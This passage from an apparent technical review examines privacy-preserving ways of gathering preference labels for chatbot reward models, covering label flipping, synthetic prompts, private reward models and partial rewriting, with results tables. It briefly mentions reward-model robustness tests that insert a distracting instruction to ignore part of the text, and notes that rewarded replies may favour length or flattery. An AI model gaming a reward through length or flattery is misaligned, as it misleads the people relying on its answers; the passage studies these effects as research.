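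A company could multiply the shrunken scores to restore the margin, but this would also magnify their errors. One such error is a bias towards long replies. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no labels flipped to 0.29 with 30% flipped. With 50% flipped, the labels contain no information about quality, yet longer replies still tended to score higher.

To test the effect on a chatbot's output, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. Wu then used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring reply and graded that choice with the model trained on unflipped labels. The benefit of picking from a larger set shrank as the flip rate rose, and disappeared at 50%. But the scores from every model trained on flipped labels rose as the set grew, so a company that watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

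### Correcting for flips during training

If a company knows roughly how often labels flip, it can allow for this when it fits the reward model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, presented a method for this at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. Let Δ be the score of the reply that the rater picked minus the score of the other. Ordinary training minimises −ln σ(Δ). The corrected version minimises

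−ln[(e^Δ + a)/(e^Δ + 1)], where a = γ/(1 − γ)

for the flip rate γ that the company assumes. If γ is zero, a is zero too, and the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

The main change is how much a surprising label moves the scores. Suppose the reward model gives A a probability of 0.99 and the label says B. In ordinary training, the correction to the score difference is proportional to 0.99, which is close to the maximum. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, that factor drops to about 0.03, so the label is treated as a probable mistake and has little effect. If the model gave A a probability of only 0.75, the factor would fall less, from 0.75 to 0.32.

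The researchers tested the method by generating 20 replies to each prompt and having the reward model choose one. GPT-5 then compared the chosen reply with the chatbot's default reply. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the chosen reply won. The datasets already contained an unknown number of wrong labels before the researchers flipped any.

| Model and task | Training | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
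|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, conversations | ordinary | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| | corrected | 81.4 | 78.9 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | ordinary | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| | corrected | 82.8 | 83.2 | 77.5 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, conversations | ordinary | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| | corrected | 67.6 | 61.8 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | ordinary | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |
| | corrected | 81.5 | 80.0 | 71.6 |

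The correction helped in every row, and it helped most where ordinary training did worst. With 40% added flips, the ordinary Qwen reward model picked conversation replies that lost to the default more often than they beat it, while the corrected model still picked better replies than the default. But the corrected models usually did worse as flips increased, because no formula can recover the information lost when labels are flipped.

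The theory assumes that one reply is simply better and that every label favoring the other is a mistake. Under that assumption, a company can safely overestimate the flip rate. But raters also disagree for good reasons. If 75% of them prefer A and no labels have been flipped, correcting for a 20% flip rate would raise the model's estimate of that share to 92%.

The method also requires the true flip rate to be below one half for every prompt. The rate can vary between prompts, provided the company assumes a rate at least as high as the highest one. As the assumed rate approaches one half, all the corrections shrink towards zero and the model learns almost nothing.

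### Errors that favour the same reply

Rewriting produces systematic label errors. They cluster on prompts that depend on personal details, because losing the city or the writer's job rarely changes which reply is better for other prompts, such as a request for a sourdough recipe. The errors probably favour general replies, and so run in one direction, as the errors of Mouhammad and colleagues' crowdworkers did.

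In the previous example, 75% of raters prefer A and 25% prefer the smoother reply B when they see the original conversation. Removing the personal details lowers A's share to 38%, while flipping each label with 40% probability would lower it to 55%. The next table gives the chance that most of the labels favour A, for different numbers of labels on pairs like this.

| Number of labels | Random flips, 55% for A | Details removed, 38% for A |
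|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 11% |
| 101 | 84% | 0.6% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | practically zero |

Collecting more labels averages out random flips, but it reinforces the errors raters make because details were removed from the conversation. If a company hired more raters to fix these errors, it would pay more for a reward model that more reliably scores general encouragement above advice about epilepsy and night work.

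The correction for random flips makes this worse. On these pairs, 62% of the labels favour B. If the company assumes a flip rate of 20%, the correction would raise the model's estimate for B from 62% to 70%. If it assumes 40%, the estimate would rise to 100%.

An average over all prompts can hide errors concentrated in a few of them. Suppose one prompt in ten resembles the nurse's and rewriting leaves the labels on the rest unchanged. The share of labels that favour the better reply then falls by 37 percentage points on the affected prompts, but by only 3.7 points overall. A reward model could easily tolerate those errors if they were spread at random, but here they would make it score the worse reply higher for one group of users.

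Experiments seem to conflict on whether it matters which pairs are flipped. Gao and colleagues tried two kinds of noise that flip labels more often when the replies are closely matched, and both did about as much harm as uniform flips at the same overall rate. But Wu nearly destroyed the signal by flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins. The resulting DeBERTa model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from one trained on clean labels, compared with 23% when Wu flipped the 30% with the largest margins.

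This is probably because Gao and colleagues' noise never made the wrong label more likely than the right one for any pair, while Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. So the flip rate within a group of similar prompts matters more than the average. If rewriting pushes the flip rate above one half for messages about illness, the reward model will learn the opposite of what those users need.

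Methods that search for suspicious labels may not find these errors. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged their score differences for each pair. The average contradicted the label for about a quarter of the pairs. A new model trained only on the most strongly contradicted labels did worse than guessing. Reversing those labels improved it, so many of them were probably wrong.

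That method finds labels that clash with the rest of the dataset. If rewriting causes the same labeling mistake across most messages about illness, all ten models would probably learn it, and their average would agree with the wrong labels. The researchers also tried standard methods for noisy labels and found them poorly suited to preferences, because those methods usually assume the same error rate for every example.

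Raters who cannot tell what the user needed may also judge by length or polish. Random guesses would only add noise, but if raters usually pick the longer reply, the reward model will learn to score long replies highly, a bias that random flips already strengthen. Letting raters decline to judge incomprehensible texts would avoid some of these labels, but it would also leave fewer labels on messages with many personal details. It would not help when a text is readable but wrong, since the rater has no reason to decline it.

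To detect such errors, a company needs labels on some original messages, obtained with the users' consent. If a test set were labelled only on rewritten text, a reward model that wrongly scored B above A would match 62% of the labels on pairs like the nurse's, so it would appear more accurate than one that had learned the right preference. Wu's statistical tests could detect flip rates as low as 10%, but they required several trained models or a reference known to be clean. The company should also report results separately for health, money and other subjects in which personal details often decide the answer.

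### Training on the rewritten text

If the chatbot writes new replies to the rewritten prompt, the labels may be correct, but the reward model learns from rewritten prompts and later scores replies to real ones. What it learned may not transfer if the rewritten prompts are garbled or contain unlikely combinations of facts.

Reward models are sensitive to small changes in wording. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change to a standard test of reward models, in which each prompt has one good reply and one bad one. Some changes were adversarial, such as adding a distracting instruction to ignore part of the text. Others imitated ordinary errors or rephrased the prompt and replies. None was meant to change which reply was better. Of seven leading reward models of the usual scoring type, the one that ranked first on the original test lost first place under 18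 of the 28 changes.

The researchers also trained a reward model of their own to give similar scores to a reply and its paraphrase. For a prompt x, a reply y and a paraphrase y′, they added the penalty

α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

to the usual training objective, with α = 10. The table compares the accuracy of this model with that of one trained in the ordinary way.

| Type of test | Ordinary, original text | Ordinary, altered text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, altered text |
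|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty improved accuracy on altered text in three of the four categories but reduced it somewhat on the original text. It also improved results when the reward model was used to choose among 64 replies or to select replies for further training. A language-model judge preferred the results from the model with the penalty in up to 59% of comparisons.

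The large drops for the ordinary model partly reflect the hostile changes. Paraphrasing alone lowered the model's accuracy by between 4.9 and 11.8 percentage points, depending on the category, which is a better guide to what mild rewriting might do.

The reward models in these tests were also trained on ordinary text and then scored altered text, while the company would do the reverse. The closest evidence is Igamberdiev and Habernal's test of DP-BART, in which classifiers trained on rewritten commands did much worse on original ones. Part of that loss comes from rewritten texts that no longer match their original labels, a problem the company avoids if its raters label the rewritten prompts.

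Differentially private rewriting resembles paraphrasing only when it is very mild. *reWordBench* required text translated into Spanish and back to keep a similarity of at least 0.7 to the original, where 1 means identical, and its word-deletion test removed one word from each text. Reviews rewritten by DP-BART fell far below 0.7 at ε = 625 and were still below it at ε = 1,875, though the comparison is rough because different models calculated the similarities. DP-Prompt can produce ordinary paraphrases only at very large privacy budgets.

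The penalty also depends on the two versions meaning the same thing. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues paraphrased only the replies, because paraphrasing prompts had worked less well in early trials. If a company applied the same penalty to original and privately rewritten prompts, the reward model would become less sensitive to the rewriting by learning to give a reply the same score whether the user had epilepsy or narcolepsy. The company would also have to train on the original messages, which the model might then memorise.

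## Synthetic prompts and partial rewriting as alternatives

Rewriting a single message privately is difficult because everything useful in the output has to come from that message. A company can instead learn what its users generally ask and have a model write similar prompts for the raters. It can also keep most of the real message and rewrite only the parts that might identify someone.

### Prompts that no user wrote

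The method of Yu and colleagues takes the first approach. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model on real prompts under central differential privacy, so that it learns to write prompts like those of users.
2. Sample a million prompts from this generator.
3. Count, with added noise, how many real prompts resemble each kind of synthetic prompt.
4. Select synthetic prompts in those proportions and send only these to raters.

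The real prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations from 2023. Yu and colleagues kept the first message of each English conversation. They dropped duplicates, messages that a filter had flagged as inappropriate, and conversations in which the publishers had redacted names. About 200,000 prompts remained, and they trained the generator on 180,000 of them.

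The generator was LLaMA 13B, an early open model from Meta. In training, each prompt contributes a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's weights that would make that prompt more probable. Private training shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, sums the gradients from a batch of 4,096 prompts, and adds random noise to the total. The privacy budget for this training is 5.94.

The generator's prompts still differ from what users write, so the program corrects the mix. It sorts the million synthetic prompts into 1,000 clusters by meaning. Each real prompt adds one to the count of its nearest cluster, which makes the average count 180. The program adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every count, then uses the noisy counts to decide how many synthetic prompts to pick from each cluster. This raised the score on MAUVE, a measure of how closely two collections of text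 match, from 0.912 to 0.975, where 1 is a perfect match.

The noisy counts add very little to the privacy loss, which totals ε = 5.98 with δ = 5 × 10^−7. The later steps add none because they are post-processing, and neither the rater nor the reward model receives the nurse's message. A chatbot writes two replies to each synthetic prompt, the rater picks one, and the reward model trains on that prompt with those replies.

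### Why a budget near 6 is workable here

A privacy budget that would ruin a single rewritten message does little harm to a collection. In the cluster counts, the nurse's message changes one count by one. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 hides that change but typically alters a count of 180 by only about 6%. Similarly, in training, noise that hides one prompt's gradient can still be small compared with what thousands of prompts have in common.

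A program that rewrites the nurse's message in isolation has no other messages to average over. If there were 1,000 possible topics, the rewritten text could stay on the original topic at most 28% of the time under strict local differential privacy at ε = 5.98.

At the same ε, synthetic prompts place no stronger formal limit on what a rater can learn than a rewritten message does. Leaving δ aside, a rater who thought a fact about the nurse had a one in 2,000 chance of being true could, in the worst case, raise that estimate to about 17%. But the worst case assumes an observer who already knows all the other prompts, and no rater does.

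The test in which Yu and colleagues planted fake phone numbers and addresses suggests that actual leakage is much lower. They also ranked each planted detail against 10,000 alternatives by how well the trained generator predicted it. For the two details that appeared once, the better rank was 50 without differential privacy and 3,566 at ε = 5.94. By chance, the better of two ranks would average about 3,300.

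Details that appeared 100 times were less well hidden, with a rank of 698. Repetition matters because the guarantee covers one prompt, not everything a user sends. If the training data included ten of the nurse's messages, the nurse's privacy budget would rise to 59.8, unless the company limited each person's total contribution during training.

Yu and colleagues also chose some training settings by comparing results on the private prompts, and their stated budget omits the small privacy loss this adds. When they repeated the search on public prompts, they got the same settings except for the limit on gradient length, so a company could probably do most of its tuning on public data.

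### The missing test with human raters

To test whether synthetic prompts are useful, Yu and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on different sets of prompts with example answers. GPT-4 then compared each model's replies to 800 real prompts with those of a baseline model trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks. Each model was trained on 180,000 prompts unless the table gives another number.

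| Training prompts | ε | Win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Real, ordinary training | no limit | 68.9% |
| Real, noise added while training the chatbot | 5.94 | 60.7% |
| Synthetic, unfiltered | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Synthetic, filtered | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Synthetic, filtered | 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic, filtered, 300,000 prompts | 5.98 | 68.1% |

Synthetic prompts at ε = 5.98 kept nearly all the benefit of real ones. Filtering mattered more than the size of the privacy budget, since filtered prompts at ε = 2.91 did better than unfiltered ones at ε = 5.94. Adding noise while training the chatbot on real prompts gave the worst result in the table.

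But no people wrote answers in this experiment. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote all of them, because human answers would have cost too much.

The reinforcement learning experiment did not involve raters either. Yu and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, using an existing reward model that other developers had trained on public preference data. Synthetic prompts gave almost the same results as real prompts throughout training, and FLAN prompts did worse. This is good evidence that synthetic prompts work in the last stage of training, but the experiment did not test the labels raters would give on those prompts.

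The labelling stage will probably work too. A synthetic prompt is usually fluent, and the rater sees the same prompt that the replies answer, so the rater can choose between them. But a reward model trained on those choices may still score replies to real prompts incorrectly. A company could test this by training one reward model on labelled synthetic prompts and another on labelled real prompts from consenting users, then comparing both on further real prompts.

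### Rare requests

Synthetic prompts reproduce common requests better than rare ones. Suppose only five of the 180,000 real prompts fall into a cluster. With noise of standard deviation 10, the noisy count will be zero or less about 31% of the time, and the program will then select nothing from that cluster. The program also can't select a kind of request that the generator never wrote, because the clusters contain only synthetic prompts.

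Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the guarantee has to hide a request that only one person makes. But the generator was also trained on public text, so it could write a prompt about epilepsy and night work without learning it from the nurse, though probably less often than users ask about such things. Yu and colleagues report averages over their test prompts, and those averages could be high even if the results for rare requests were poor.

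Long prompts are also at risk, because they tend to have larger gradients, which the program shrinks more. When Yu and colleagues set a low limit on gradient length, the generator wrote shorter prompts. They compromised on a higher limit, since raising it too far would require more noise. A short prompt has less room for the personal details that make one reply better than another, so a bias towards short prompts would leave the reward model with fewer labels on cases like the nurse's.

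### False statements from models trained with noise

Models trained with differential privacy also make more factual errors, as Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI, most of them on products too recent to be in the model's original training data. They then gave the model article titles, had it write the articles, and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia.

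On the AI articles, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The difference between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 16 was not statistically significant when results were averaged by topic. Before any fine-tuning, 32.9% of claims were correct, so the model gained nothing measurable at ε = 8. On science articles, whose subjects often appear in older text, the drop from ordinary fine-tuning to ε = 8 was smaller, from 56.1% to 53.5%.

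Five graduate students also rated claims from a sample of the AI articles. Among the articles that had scored at least 50% in the automatic check, the average accuracy rating fell from 0.51 without privacy to 0.43 at ε = 16. The share of claims that the source supported fell from 0.54 to 0.32.

The noise seems to cause this by spreading probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Ramesh and colleagues found that a privately trained model learns a fact only if the fact recurs several times in the training data. Otherwise, the model tends to write something false instead of leaving the subject out. It also repeats the same falsehoods, so they would not average out over many samples.

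A generator of prompts should do less harm than a generator of articles, because most prompts ask for information instead of supplying it. But a synthetic prompt might contain a false claim, such as that a neurologist had prescribed insulin for epilepsy. The better reply would question this, but a rater without medical knowledge might prefer one that accepted it. The company can use an ordinary model to write the replies, since replies to a synthetic prompt need no further privacy protection. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private fine-tuning did not significantly damage what the model had learned before, so a generator that was already trained on basic medicine should keep most of that knowledge.

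### Protecting conversations that raters have already read

Two methods from 2026 apply central differential privacy after raters have labelled real conversations. The first, DPPrefSyn by Gao and Yang, learns people's preferences from the private labels and uses what it learns to label replies to public prompts.

DPPrefSyn turns each prompt and reply into an embedding. It subtracts the embedding of the rejected reply from that of the preferred one, so the difference represents what the rater liked. It compresses each difference to 20 numbers and sorts the results into five clusters, meant to capture groups of people with similar tastes. It then trains a simple reward model on each cluster. It adds noise during the compression, clustering and training.

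To make new data, a public chatbot writes five replies to each public prompt. The program picks a cluster at random, favoring larger ones, and scores the replies with that cluster's reward model. The highest and lowest scorers become the preferred and rejected replies in a new training pair.

The published algorithm has a small gap in its privacy guarantee because it uses exact cluster sizes counted from the private data, and the privacy proof does not account for this count. Adding noise to five numbers would be an easy fix.

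Gao and Yang's main comparison uses Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and Anthropic's public preference dataset. GPT-4o judged the trained model's replies against the preferred replies in the test data. At ε = 2, the model trained on synthetic pairs won 56.48% of comparisons. Training on the real pairs gave 37.02% with noise at the same ε and 38.72% without noise. Gao and Yang contrast the synthetic result with the 37.02% figure, which they describe as training on real data.

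Synthetic pairs therefore did better than even real pairs without privacy, so something other than the privacy method must explain most of the advantage. Much of it probably comes from the replies, which LLaMA-7B-chat wrote for the synthetic pairs. Gao and Yang tested this on OpenAssistant, another public dataset, at ε = 4. Private training on the real pairs gave a win rate of 6.12%. Replacing the replies with ones from LLaMA-7B-chat raised it to 9.52%, while DPPrefSyn reached 11.85%. Better replies account for 3.4 points of DPPrefSyn's 5.7-point advantage over private training on the real pairs.

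The choice of chatbot can also reverse the result. With replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPPrefSyn did worse than private training on real pairs for two of the three models that Gao and Yang trained. One was Qwen-3-4B, which won 51.7% of comparisons with DPPrefSyn and 54.9% with private training on real pairs. With replies from a Qwen chatbot, DPPrefSyn raised Qwen-3-4B's win rate to 86.5%.

The second method, from *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026), is simpler and adds noise only when training the reward model. The reward model keeps the weights of Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google chatbot, fixed and trains one final layer that turns the chatbot's internal representation of a prompt and reply into a score. For each new prompt, the unchanged chatbot writes several replies and the private reward model picks the highest-scoring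 one. This step uses none of the privacy budget because the chatbot never trains on private records.

Their theory shows how cheap central privacy can be with enough data. With n labelled pairs and d features in the reward model, the loss in quality compared with the best possible policy is at most of order

d/n + d/(n²ε²)

apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how far the policy may move from the original chatbot. The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the second is the cost of privacy. The second is smaller whenever n is above 1/ε². At ε = 0.5 that is only four pairs, so even if the omitted factors are large, privacy should cost very little with tens of thousands of pairs.

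Cho and Sun trained the reward model on 32,000 pairs from the Anthropic dataset. It ranked 58.9% of the test pairs correctly at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. They attribute the small difference to the fixed chatbot, which limits what the final layer can learn. Two other methods, which add noise while training the chatbot itself, scored between 52% and 53%. These scores are only loosely comparable with the reward model's, because Cho and Sun measured how often the chatbot gave the preferred reply a higher total probability. That measure tends to favour short replies.

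Both guarantees cover the prompt, the replies and the label together, while label differential privacy covers only the label. Both limit what anyone can learn about the nurse from the trained model or the synthetic pairs, but neither protects the nurse from the rater, who read the original message to label it.

This objection does not apply if users label their own conversations, as they do on Chatbot Arena. A company that collected votes this way could train a private reward model on them without showing the messages to anyone. The nurse would also know better than a rater whether a reply suited a night worker with epilepsy. But users may vote for replies that flatter them, and an outside reviewer might catch the flattery.

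### Rewriting only the identifying passages

With partial rewriting, the rater still sees a real message. *DP-IPI* (Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed version, a program for clinical notes. A language model trained on about 6,200 examples from 100 hospital discharge summaries marks indirect identifiers, which are details such as a patient's job, family, appearance or criminal record that could identify someone in combination. The program then uses DP-MLM to replace each token in the marked passages and leaves all other text unchanged.

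Baroud and colleagues tested the program on hospital notes with names and similar details already removed. They trained classifiers to predict what happened to each patient. The scores in the first three rows below are out of 100, and random guessing would score 50.

To test privacy, they had a language model write a short biography of each patient from the original note. An attacker trained on these biographies then tried to recognise the patients from biographies based on the rewritten notes. Another language model counted the identifying details that survived in each note. The rewriting used ε = 25 per token, and the last column shows the results when all remaining tokens were also lightly rewritten at ε = 100.

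| Measure | Original notes | Everything rewritten | Detected passages rewritten | Detected passages plus light rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting procedures | 80.1 | 66.9 | 80.1 | 74.2 |
| Predicting death in hospital | 76.1 | 66.8 | 75.4 | 70.7 |
| Predicting length of stay | 66.8 | 61.2 | 66.1 | 62.7 |
| Patients recognised among 500 | 99.3% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| Patients recognised among 50 | 99.6% | 26.8% | 26.0% | 11.2% |
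| Identifying details per note | 14.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

Rewriting only the detected passages kept nearly all of the medical information and stopped the attacker about as well as rewriting everything. The light rewriting made patients harder to recognise but lowered accuracy by several points. The number of surviving details rose, so privacy improved by one measure and worsened by the other.

In the nurse's prompt, a program like this would probably change the job, the city and perhaps "last week", but keep "epilepsy" because it is medical information. The rater could still see why reply A is better, and reply A would still match the prompt as long as the program kept "night" and the reply did not mention nursing. Partial rewriting should therefore produce more reliable labels than full rewriting. Nobody has tested this with preference labels, but crowdworkers' topic labels stayed accurate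 when simple placeholders replaced personal details.

However, the rater would still learn the diagnosis and would only find it harder to tell whose it was. Baroud and colleagues' attack probably understates the risk that someone like the nurse would be recognized, because they instructed the model to leave medical information out of the biographies. A cousin on the same ward who had heard about a colleague's seizure would look for that information.

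### What the detector misses

Text that the detector does not mark reaches the rater unchanged. In Baroud and colleagues' test, the detector found 94% of the identifying passages, but about two-thirds of the test examples were expressions of time, which are easy to find. It found only 37% of the passages about circumstances, such as what was happening when the patient fell ill, and 69% of those about appearance. Each of these two figures is based on about 30 examples. Without times and the names of healthcare facilities and staff, the overall figure falls to about 81%.

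Small error rates add up within a message. Suppose a message contains five identifying passages and the detector has the same independent chance of finding each one. If that chance is 94%, the rater would still see at least one identifying passage in about 27% of such messages. If it is 81%, the figure rises to about 65%. The detector could perform worse on chatbot conversations, since it was trained on hospital notes, which have a more regular structure.

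Baroud and colleagues state that the differential privacy guarantee applies only to the tokens that the program perturbs, so it does not cover these misses. If the detector misses "Leeds", the rewritten message always contains "Leeds", and the message as a whole has no finite ε. Even for the perturbed tokens the guarantee is weak, because at ε = 25 the odds can rise by a factor of about 72 billion. Lightly rewriting the remaining tokens gives every token a finite ε, but at ε = 100 per token the total for a 400-word note is in the tens of thousands.

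Rewriting can also leave detected passages nearly unchanged. In an invented patient file that Baroud and colleagues use as an example, the patient is a former union carpenter whose wife is head librarian at a community college. The rewritten file still mentions a union carpenter and a librarian at a community college. It also changes the patient's tobacco use to alcohol use, which could mislead a rater comparing two pieces of health advice.

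A company could adjust the detector to mark more text, which would reduce the misses but also remove more of what the rater needs. If the detector marked everything, the method would become full rewriting with DP-MLM.

### The options compared

The table compares these methods with the earlier ones. "Trusted" means trusted with the nurse's original words. Every option except rewriting on the user's device requires trusting the company, so the column mainly shows whether the nurse must also trust the rater.

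| Option | Guarantee | Unit protected | Who must be trusted | Evidence on preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rewriting under local differential privacy | Strict limit, but readable text needs ε in the hundreds or thousands | One message | Company | None; topic labels had F1 scores of 0.55 to 0.94 at ε = 10,000 |
| Word replacement under metric differential privacy | Limit weakens as texts differ more | One message | Company | None |
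| Placeholders for personal details | None | Whatever the filter finds | Company, and rater for the rest | None from raters; topic labels had F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Partial rewriting (DP-IPI) | Covers only the rewritten tokens | One detected token | Company, and rater for the rest | None |
| Synthetic prompts | Central, ε = 5.98 in the main test | One prompt | Company | None from raters; chatbots trained almost as well as on real prompts |
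| Label flipping | Local, for the label only | One label | Company and rater | At ε = 1, 60% of test pairs ranked correctly, against 65% without privacy |
| DPPrefSyn | Central, ε from 0.5 to 8 | One labelled conversation | Company and rater | Learns from human labels on original text; 56% win rate at ε = 2 |
| Private reward model | Central, ε from 0.5 to 2 | One labelled conversation | Company, and rater unless users label their own | Learns from human labels on original text; about 59% of test pairs ranked correctly |
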